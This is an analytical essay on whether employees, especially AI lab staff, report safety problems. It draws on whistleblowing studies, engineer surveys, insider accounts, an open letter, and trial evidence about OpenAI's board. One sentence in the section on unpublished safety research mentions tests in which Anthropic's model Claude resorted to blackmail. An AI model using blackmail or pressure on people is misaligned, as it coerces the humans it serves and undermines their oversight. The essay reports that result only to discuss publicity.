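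The original result may have been a fluke, banks may differ, or banks with worse cultures may have declined to take part. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. A bank that suspects it has a bad culture has good reason to refuse. An AI company would have the same reason to turn away researchers who wanted to study how its staff see their role, so a finding from one that agreed might not hold at the others.

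Cohn and colleagues suggested that bankers take a professional oath, as doctors do, to make them think about society and not just their own short-term gain. Someone could propose the same for AI engineers, but Cohn and colleagues say in their summary of the study that nobody has yet tested whether an oath would work for bankers.

### What people say they would do

Much of the research on duty relies on imagined situations because whistleblowers are hard to find and few companies want researchers asking about misconduct. But people overestimate how often they would report. In one experiment that Dungan and colleagues cite, only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance.

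Stated intentions may also be a poor guide to which people are more likely to report. The meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they had done. One would expect this if people try to give consistent answers. Someone who has just ticked a box to say that honesty matters to them will probably also tick the box to say they would report fraud.

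People's intentions to report can differ greatly from what they do. Dungan and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning said they were more likely to report. A field experiment on actual reporting found the opposite.

In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) is more optimistic about stated intentions. He criticises the 2005 meta-analysis for combining studies with different designs and for lacking data on several factors. He surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company said whether they had reported it, and the others said whether they would. On a five-point scale, with actual reports scored as 5 and silence as 1, real decisions averaged 2.70, which means that about 42% of these employees had reported. Imagined decisions averaged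 3.35.

Oelrich found that largely the same factors mattered for people who had faced a real decision and people who imagined one. Employees who feared retaliation reported less, and those whose companies had compliance measures such as training and a code of conduct reported more. But fear seemed to matter more in real decisions. In his main comparison, each extra point of fear lowered the reporting score by 0.32 in real cases and by 0.08 in imagined ones. Part of that gap comes from scoring every real decision as a 1 or a 5, which exaggerates differences. When Oelrich limited the imagined cases to people who were very likely or very unlikely to report, the effect of fear did not differ significantly between the two groups.

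Oelrich's results conflict with the federal survey, in which fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do but not what they had done. Oelrich asked about the fears employees had before they decided whether to report, whereas the question in the federal survey was about a future case. His measure of fear also included doubts about whether anyone would investigate properly, so it partly measured hopelessness. His study can't show whether a sense of duty makes people report, because he did not measure moral motives.

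If most engineers at AI companies said in a survey that they would report a dangerous model, the survey would probably overstate how many would do it. It might also understate how much a threat to their careers would deter them.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Researchers can also avoid imagined situations by studying people who are known to have reported. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and other sources.

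Of the 30 whistleblowers, 26 (87%) were judged to have a moral motive, and there was too little evidence to decide about the other four. Eight (27%) had a financial motive, and ten (33%) seemed to hold a grudge. These groups overlap, and between 7% and 37% of the whistleblowers acted for moral reasons alone. The share with a financial motive is weak evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

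We can't conclude from this sample that moral motives cause people to report, because everyone in it reported and there is nobody to compare them with. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees who know about a safety problem (all the numbers in this example are invented).

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who care about harm to the public | 900 | 500 |
| How many of them report | 45 (5%) | 45 (9%) |
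| Employees who don't care | 100 | 500 |
| How many of them report | 5 (5%) | 5 (1%) |
| Share of whistleblowers who care | 90% | 90% |

Caring about the public makes no difference to whether someone reports at Company A, but it makes a person nine times as likely to report at Company B. A researcher who interviewed only the whistleblowers would find the same thing at both companies. To detect the difference, the researcher would also need to know how many of the silent employees cared about the public.

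Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem, known as selecting on the dependent variable, and tried to reduce it by gathering information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found too little to publish. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though all of them had filed lawsuits that could have paid them large sums. That makes it less likely that only people with no hope of a reward have moral motives. But those whistleblowers had all come forward too. The federal survey is much better evidence on this point because it includes 1,312 people who saw something wrong and told nobody.

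The sample can't show how risky reporting is, either. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including at least six who lost their jobs unjustly and four who received death threats. But these were famous cases, and retaliation helps make a case famous. Employees whose managers thank them and fix the problem rarely appear on Wikipedia. On the other hand, the sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent because they feared retaliation.

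The cases show that moral motives are common among people who take large risks to report, often alongside resentment or hope of a reward. Even if an AI company discredits a whistleblower by pointing to a real grudge, the safety problem they reported may still exist.

### Loyalty to a good cause

In most of these studies, loyalty means protecting a friend, a colleague or an employer at someone else's expense. But people who believe their organisation does good may also stay silent for the public's sake. Staff at a hospital or a charity, for example, may fear that a scandal would stop patients from seeking treatment or donors from giving.

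Someone who believes in the organisation and trusts its leaders may also see a failed safeguard as an honest mistake that the leaders will soon fix, and wait for better proof before reporting it. In the federal survey, each additional point of doubt about whether the wrongdoing was serious enough or the evidence strong enough was associated with 17% lower odds of reporting, a slightly larger reduction than for loyalty.

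US federal agencies exist to serve the public, so it is reasonable to look for this kind of loyalty among their employees. One survey statement was about making enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency. Dungan and colleagues counted agreement with it as concern for others, because answers to it tended to match answers about serving the public, but acknowledged that it could equally mean loyalty. Worry about the agency's reputation, however, was part of the loyalty scale, and employees who scored higher on that scale were more likely to stay silent. A devoted civil servant might score highly on both concern for others and loyalty.

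According to the survey's estimates, an employee one point above average on both concern for the public and loyalty would have about a 61% chance of reporting, compared with 57% for the average employee. Loyalty would cancel about half the effect of concern for the public. This calculation assumes that the two effects simply add up. If people who identify their agency with the public good treat loyalty and concern for the public as the same thing, loyalty could reduce reporting more than its average effect suggests.

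The survey gives less support to the prediction that public-spirited employees will report problems internally but not to outsiders. Of the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, 359 went outside their agency, most of them after or as well as reporting internally. Neither concern for others nor loyalty predicted who went outside. Employees were more likely to report only internally if they thought their agency was fair or if it had taught them about their rights as whistleblowers. So if staff at an AI company raise many concerns internally and few outside it, this may be because they trust their managers to listen, not because they believe going public would help a more reckless rival.

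People can lose that trust. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it.

Loyalty can also favour reporting. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hildreth and others in which thinking about loyalty to a group made its members more willing to report unethical behaviour. This seems to contradict the essay experiments, but a loyal member may report a problem to save the group from it. Waytz and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowing by presenting it as a "larger loyalty" to society. This appeal may have little effect on employees who believe their company's success is good for society, unless they also believe that disclosing the problem would help the company.

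## How AI staff describe their responsibility to speak up

Studies of civil servants and online volunteers give only indirect evidence of how AI engineers would behave, so several researchers have asked engineers themselves. Most respondents work outside the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most advanced models. Their answers still help show whether engineers stay silent because they think safety is someone else's job or because speaking up would do them too much harm.

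### Engineers who see problems and leave them alone

Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist supervised by Caroline Jay, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could easily identify inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu says more training for individuals won't solve the problem, because raising concerns harms engineers professionally and their employers don't reward careful work.

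This supports the prediction that incentives determine whether people speak up. But the university's announcement omits how many engineers Vlasceanu interviewed and whether any worked at a frontier lab. People who agree to an interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues. They also have a reason to blame their employer for problems they did nothing about, since otherwise they would have to blame themselves. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

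*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), which covers AI practitioners in various roles and industries, not frontier lab staff specifically, also blames organisations more than individual indifference. It adds that deadlines and performance targets can narrow people's moral reasoning. An engineer under that pressure may never recognise a problem clearly enough to decide whether to report it, in which case a reward for reporting would have little effect.

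For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024, without focusing on frontier labs. About 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work, and more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said that if they felt pressured to build a feature that restricted people's freedoms, such as one that could help a government spy on its citizens, they would build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

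People tend to overestimate how often they would object, so 26% is probably too high. But the question was mainly about whether to build something, and a developer could build the feature and still warn someone about it later.

About 15% of the developers in the survey worked on tools meant to support democracy, such as online voting or fact-checking. They reported no less pressure than the others, and 68% of them had seen their product unintentionally undermine the ideals it was supposed to serve. Working on a product with a public purpose evidently didn't remove the conflict, though the survey doesn't show whether these developers were more likely to tell anyone.

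Among developers at small start-ups, 38% said that their product was harming society overall, compared with 11% at large companies. Only about 63 respondents worked at small start-ups, so the 38% figure is imprecise. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may work on riskier ideas, or that staff at large companies may be more cautious about admitting harm. If caution explains part of the difference, a survey of a large AI company would understate how worried its staff are.

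Besides fear, a lack of guidance can keep people from acting on safety concerns. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed another 86 practitioners. Most were well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them, especially when choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of clear policies and guidance. This explanation may apply less to frontier labs, which employ safety specialists and write much of the guidance themselves.

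### What happens after an engineer objects

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, describe in more detail what happens once engineers act on their concerns. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers on six continents and interviewed 21 of them. They did not sample frontier labs, and only 35 of the respondents worked at companies with 1,000 or more employees. The study can't show how common ethical concerns are, because they recruited through social media, message boards and a developer meetup, and asked about concerns people had already had.

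An objection's success depended partly on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer found an error in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, and the company welcomed the report, investigated and traced the problem to a data-entry mistake. The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and could have wrongly denied people insurance. The client said she didn't care, the manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer resigned. Another interviewee, at a payday lender, saw no point in raising a concern about the business model, because it would amount to asking the founders to shut the company down.

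Fixing a bug in a safeguard usually helps an AI company, while a warning that it is training models too quickly threatens its plans. An engineer might report the bug within an hour and never mention the concern about speed. A company could therefore receive many internal reports but few about its most serious problems.

Widder and colleagues also found that people's finances affected what they felt able to do. Engineers cited dependants, debts and work visas as reasons to keep quiet. Some who acted had savings, and one had received life insurance money after a parent's death and no longer needed the salary. This is consistent with the finding that American workers filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose. But having money doesn't protect people from being shut out of a small industry. A contractor in the aid sector who raised an ethical concern recalled a director saying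 that the contractor's career there was pretty much over.

A pleasant workplace could also discourage objections. Some respondents found it harder to raise a concern with a boss they liked, and one said working remotely had made speaking up easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Others said trust and easy access to executives helped. A friendly culture may therefore encourage people to mention problems to their manager but discourage them from going over the manager's head.

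Engineers often presented moral concerns as business ones. A machine-learning researcher worried that a system for identifying people's faces would enable surveillance. He argued that the team didn't have enough staff to build it, and persuaded his managers to build a narrower system that checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Another engineer said that successes in ethics were really about marketing.

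People choose their words carefully when they want something from their boss, which makes role framing harder to study. Internal documents may make employees look more self-interested than they are. Anyone who read only the machine-learning researcher's messages to his managers, for example, would conclude that he cared about staffing.

### Whether safety is part of the job

Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, came closer to measuring how people see their role. She asked practising engineers, not specifically AI lab staff, whether technology can be biased and whether dealing with bias is part of their professional responsibility. Vinson reports in *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?* that about a third did not believe technology could be biased. Engineers who strongly separated technical work from social, political and cultural concerns were significantly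 less likely to recognise bias or to think addressing it was their responsibility.

A narrow view of the job may therefore prevent disclosure before fear or reward has any effect. The simple rule for deciding whether to speak applies only to someone who knows about a problem and is deciding whether to report it. An engineer who feels responsible only for the code might not look for harm to outsiders, or might see it and not consider it a safety problem.

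Causation could also run the other way, since engineers who think technology is neutral would see no bias to feel responsible for. Cech measured what engineers believed, not whether they reported problems. Safety staff at a frontier lab are also unlikely to doubt that models can be dangerous, because their job is to find dangers. Her result probably applies more to engineers who work on products or infrastructure and come across a problem by accident.

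In other research, Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli found that ethics teaching in core engineering courses was linked to a stronger sense of public responsibility later. This seems to conflict with Vlasceanu's doubts about training, but Vlasceanu interviewed people who already recognised the risks, while many of Cech's engineers did not. Teaching might help people notice problems without making it safer to report them.

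*Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical paper that draws on earlier studies of AI developers, concludes that many of them see themselves as responsible for more than their role. But they lack a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices. A doctor who disagrees with a hospital can appeal to the standards of the wider medical profession, whereas an AI researcher who disagrees with an employer has colleagues elsewhere but no comparable institution to appeal to.

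In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) find that AI developers' values and ideology differ significantly from those of the broader public. An engineer could therefore want to serve the public but disagree with it about which problems it needs to hear about. For example, someone who worries mainly about human extinction might not think a biased hiring tool is worth arguing about with a manager.

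Even people whose job is to raise concerns may have little effect. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 ethics workers at technology companies, a broader group than frontier labs. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported in an article on the research that some product teams avoided working with ethics staff, who had no authority to insist on a review, and that managers sometimes refused to delay a launch for a fix.

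These workers formally had a public-serving role but struggled to get anyone to act. If the hypothetical engineer concluded from past experience that reporting the flawed safeguard had a 2% chance of helping rather than 10%, the value of reporting would fall from \$300,000 to \$60,000. Ignoring internal reports can therefore discourage future ones even if nobody is punished.

### Accounts from inside the frontier labs

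The company Gladstone AI gave an early account of what frontier lab staff thought about speaking out in a report for the US State Department. It spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab had too few measures to contain a human-level AI system, even though it expected to build one soon.

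Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said many of these people believed they would probably lose their influence over key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to matching the prediction that seeing one's role as serving the public can reduce outside disclosure. But such people don't necessarily stay silent. These people told a government contractor about their concerns, effectively on condition that nobody would learn who they were or which company they meant.

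Harris was describing other people's reasons, though, and wanting to keep one's influence sounds better than wanting to keep one's salary. Both motives lead to the same behaviour, and a senior employee could easily have both. Perrigo doesn't say how many of the 200 experts worked at the labs, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this reasoning was.

Current and former frontier lab staff told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, in 2025 that many employees did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences from an official report and thought dismissal was less likely.

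Subtle consequences are especially hard to address with laws against retaliation. An employee who is fired can challenge a specific, dated decision in court, but one who stops getting invitations to important meetings may never be able to prove why. Discomfort about asking how to report a problem also matters, because the question suggests that the person has one to report.

AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, and employees who distrust their company are probably more willing to talk to AIWI. When it published these accounts, it did not say how many people it had interviewed. Few of the companies had made their reporting policies public at the time, so outsiders could not check whether the distrust was justified. AIWI itself had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system.

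A larger survey may help. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels are available. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be out yet.

Because the survey is anonymous and respondents don't have to name their employer, AIWI plans to screen out impostors by controlling recruitment, asking questions that only insiders could answer and looking for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. On its website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. AIWI may mean different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could easily put off a nervous engineer.

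The topics AIWI lists also don't include how employees see their role. The results could show whether staff fear retaliation or distrust internal channels, which would help test the prediction about incentives. They would be less useful for testing whether staff who feel a duty to the public report more than colleagues who face the same risks.

### Insiders who did speak

AIWI has also published 22 case studies of people who raised concerns. Six involve named whistleblowers, some from companies that aren't frontier labs, such as Tesla. In four of these six, the whistleblower went to someone inside the company before going outside. That is roughly in line with Beri and Baker's cases from other industries, in which half of the whistleblowers first reported internally.

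The other 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, involve anonymous sources at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and all reached the public through journalists. AIWI says that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces disclosure by named people. That could reflect growing fear, but the companies have also grown and more journalists cover them. AIWI selected the 22 cases from more than 70 it had found, so the numbers don't measure how often either kind of disclosure happens.

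Anonymous sources take a smaller risk, but companies can increase it by trying to identify them. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with those records and work out which employees had seen the information. An engineer who knows about such a tool has reason to think retaliation is more likely, even if the company never uses it to trace a safety report.

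AIWI used public sources and asked the whistleblowers for comment, but did not contact the companies. Like Beri and Baker's sample, its collection excludes people who stayed silent, so it can show which routes whistleblowers used but not why they spoke up when others didn't.

### Safety research that stays inside the company

Employees can also learn about a safety problem through research that the company then decides not to publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. This restriction would hold back findings that outsiders can't easily discover. But another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control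 very advanced AI, had mostly been free to publish before the company disbanded it.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on strategically important papers on generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival systems. One former scientist thought the company now cared more about products than about sharing results for the public good.

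Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account of their company. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work involved. The comparison between companies is weak because only a few people gave these accounts and the Anthropic researchers still worked there.

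Most unpublished safety research probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to interest anyone else. Some findings, such as an unfixed flaw in a model's safeguards, could help people misuse the model if published. Other work improves both safety and performance, so a company might keep it secret to protect its lead without hiding any danger.

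A better test would compare how often companies publish favourable and unfavourable findings. If a lab releases 60% of the studies that make its models look safe and 20% of those that make them look dangerous (invented figures), lack of time is an unlikely explanation unless the unfavourable papers take much more work. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know what the company left unpublished. The closest thing to direct evidence is an allegation in AIWI's case studies that OpenAI suppressed research on AI's negative economic effects while publishing more favourable work. The allegation comes from anonymous insiders and concerns economic harm rather than a flaw in a model.

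Disclosing safety problems can also bring bad publicity. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, many news stories treated the result as a scandal about Claude. Companies that ran similar tests and said nothing would have avoided those headlines. Even a manager who cares about the public could learn from this to keep such results private.

### Signing "Pacing the Frontier"

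In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later wrote in a post that Zvi reproduces that she and 1,385 others had signed. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

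Her guess implies that the labs have between about 13,900 and 17,300 employees. The true share could be lower if some signatories worked at other AI companies, and it depends heavily on whether sales, legal and office staff count. The letter is still better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because signing it had real-world consequences.

But the letter expressed a view about the direction of the industry rather than disclosing a safety problem. Signatories did not have to reveal a failed test, accuse a manager or share anything confidential. They also signed alongside many others, and a company could hardly dismiss a tenth of the industry's workforce. In Widder and colleagues' study, one engineer said that managers take a threat to resign more seriously when it comes from a large group. Brookings' *Researchers united* similarly argues that no single employee at an AI lab could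 probably stop the release of a risky model, but that organised staff would have more power.

Leaving aside any sense of duty, reporting the flawed safeguard was worth \$300,000 less to the hypothetical engineer than staying silent. Suppose that signing the letter carries a 1% chance of the \$2 million loss the engineer feared from retaliation, and that one more signature achieves nothing. The expected loss from signing is then \$20,000, so engineers would sign if they valued fulfilling their duty at more than that. Those who valued it at between \$20,000 and \$300,000 would sign the letter but not report the safeguard.

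Company leaders' views probably lowered the risk of signing further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Those who signed in July could not have been sure of this support, though many must have had some idea of what their bosses thought. Agreeing with a chief executive that the whole industry should slow down is much easier than telling them that next week's release is unsafe.

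Employees at OpenAI also seem to have had considerable freedom to express general criticism. Tomek Korbak, another safety researcher there, wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and a colleague over their handling of sensitive information. The three dispute the charge, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for speaking out. Whatever happened in that case, employees who share specific information with outsiders take a risk that they don't take by only stating an opinion.

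The letter also doesn't show that the roughly 90% who didn't sign put their own interests first. Some may have opposed its proposals, doubted that the government would act or never seen it. Others may have preferred to argue for the same thing inside their company, as the staff who spoke to Gladstone did. To learn whether signatories are more likely to disclose safety problems, a researcher would need to follow both groups and compare what they reported when something went wrong.

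## What OpenAI's founders said in private, and what its board was told

AI staff who speak to researchers or sign open letters know that others will judge their words. In 2026 a lawsuit made public some notes that OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017, apparently without expecting outsiders to read them. The notes are rare evidence of how AI executives think about money and mission in private.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it \$38 million. He left its board in 2018 after failing to gain control, and later started a for-profit rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and profiting from it. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was trying to hurt a competitor.

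The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Three weeks later an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial produced plenty of evidence about the founders' motives but no ruling on them, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

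### Brockman's journal

In 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise far more money than donors would give, and Musk wanted to control it. Brockman wrote in his journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to \$1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' freedom to decide for themselves and "the economics". Fortune (2026) quotes these lines from a court order and dates them to September 2017, though other outlets give different dates.

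Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Brockman wanted to be a billionaire more than he wanted to serve humanity. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost \$30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the company's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back \$29 Billion* (2026). Brockman said he had been deciding whether to let Musk take full control or go ahead with plans to raise capital as a for-profit, Sherwood News reported.

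The entry fits both explanations, because Brockman mentioned control and money together. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed taking 11% of the new company each, according to Local News Matters. A stake of that size would be worth \$1 billion once the company was worth about \$9 billion, so his question was a serious one. But the \$30 billion figure is little evidence of what he wanted in 2017. Microsoft's technology chief testified that when the company was deciding whether to invest in OpenAI, after Musk had left, most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, concluded that the importance of profit in OpenAI's change of structure remains in dispute.

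By November 2017, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included two more board seats for him. Brockman's notes from 6 November are partly about what they could honestly tell Musk. Musk's lawyers quoted short extracts from the notes in a court filing, and OpenAI replied by publishing longer ones in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

| What Brockman wrote | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
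|---|---|---|
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | He was hiding a plan for a for-profit | He would not make a promise he might break |
| Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | He admitted deceiving Musk | He feared what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms and converted later, and they never accepted |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew that converting without Musk was immoral | The founders had moral doubts about pushing Musk out, and did not remove him |

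The longer extracts help OpenAI's case somewhat. Just before the line about honesty, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them creating a for-profit without a nasty fight. He may therefore have been imagining how Musk would describe a future dispute, but he himself applied the word "correctly" to that description.

Brockman also drafted what they should tell Musk: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Soon afterwards he wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI says the founders had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit, but had discussed removing him from the board only in private. Brockman was evidently reluctant to lie, yet his draft didn't mention that they wanted Musk out, which Musk would have wanted to know. An executive could handle a safety problem the same way, by answering questions truthfully but volunteering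 nothing.

Other founders had mixed motives too. According to notes from a meeting that day, Altman cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated and free of distractions, whether in a nonprofit or a company. Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic" in some form. But according to OpenAI, his opponent in the lawsuit, he also said he needed majority ownership and wanted to accumulate \$80 billion for a city on Mars.

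Both sides chose their extracts to win a case. The extracts are about fundraising and control and date from five years before ChatGPT, so they can show how the founders weighed money against mission, but not whether they concealed a dangerous flaw in a model.

### What directors heard about products and safety reviews

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to keep the company to its mission, but it relied on executives to tell it what they were doing. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) noted that the announcement gave no details. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said a few weeks later that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to another Fortune report (2023).

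Toner later testified at the trial that directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's. Directors can't ask whether a product is safe if they don't know about it, but failing to tell them about a launch isn't the same as hiding a safety problem.

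A dispute about GPT-4 is more relevant. According to a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The journalist Ronan Farrow described a similar episode in which Toner asked for the paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Both accounts depend on what Toner found, so they may not be independent. If they are accurate, the board received false information about whether a safety check had taken place. Neither account establishes that Altman knew the information was false or that the enhancements were dangerous.

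Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, their expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, was only assuming this allegation was true when he testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony is better evidence because it describes her own conversation with Altman, but it concerns what he told a colleague, not the board.

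Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The memo predates both Musk's lawsuit and Sutskever's departure to found his own AI company, so neither event can explain the accusation.

Altman rejected these descriptions under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). When Toner repeated her accusations in 2024, OpenAI responded in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that an independent review had found that the board's decision to remove Altman was not based on concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The review also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

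These conclusions are compatible with much of what Toner alleged, since she had also said that the dismissal was about trust. Knowing why the directors acted does not establish whether the information they received was accurate, and conduct can be misleading without mandating removal. Transformer notes a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Anyone who feared retaliation would have had good reason to keep quiet. But the investigators may also have seen documents and heard explanations that weakened the case against Altman.

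Murati and Sutskever both gave directors damaging information about Altman and then supported his return. Murati said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever said he signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement because he wanted to save the company. This partly fits the prediction that people who think their company must succeed will limit what they tell outsiders. Both had already spoken up internally, but the fear of destroying OpenAI influenced which outcome they would accept. About 95% of the staff also signed the letter. Many of them presumably believed in the mission and many owned equity, so we can't tell from their signatures which motive mattered more.

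The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave the public no example, and Murati testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification. They may have had legal reasons for saying so little, but employees had to decide whom to support without knowing what the board knew.

### From wanting money to withholding information

The clearest evidence of a wish for wealth concerns Brockman in 2017, while the directors' main complaints concern Altman in 2022 and 2023, so the two parts of the record together don't show that OpenAI's leaders hid safety problems to get rich.

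Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct equity in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers also drew attention to Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He could therefore gain financially from OpenAI's success, though less directly than Brockman. He also had incentives besides money, such as keeping his job and staying ahead of competitors.

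Altman could also have behaved this way because he saw his role as serving the public. He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Someone who believes that might see a director's objections as an obstacle to the mission, and tell the board less in the belief that this would benefit the public. Or Altman may have misunderstood what the safety committee had approved. The published evidence can't rule out any of these explanations.

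Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley blamed incentives, writing in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Their opinion deserves attention because they had watched the company closely. But they saw only that information was missing or wrong, and had to infer why. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Her testimony is evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone hid a safety problem because of it.

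Even a strong wish for money may be poor evidence of concealment if most founders share it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of executives who hide safety problems want to be billionaires, and so do 80% of those who don't. If we start with an estimate of 20% that an executive is hiding something, learning that they want to be a billionaire should raise it only to 22%.

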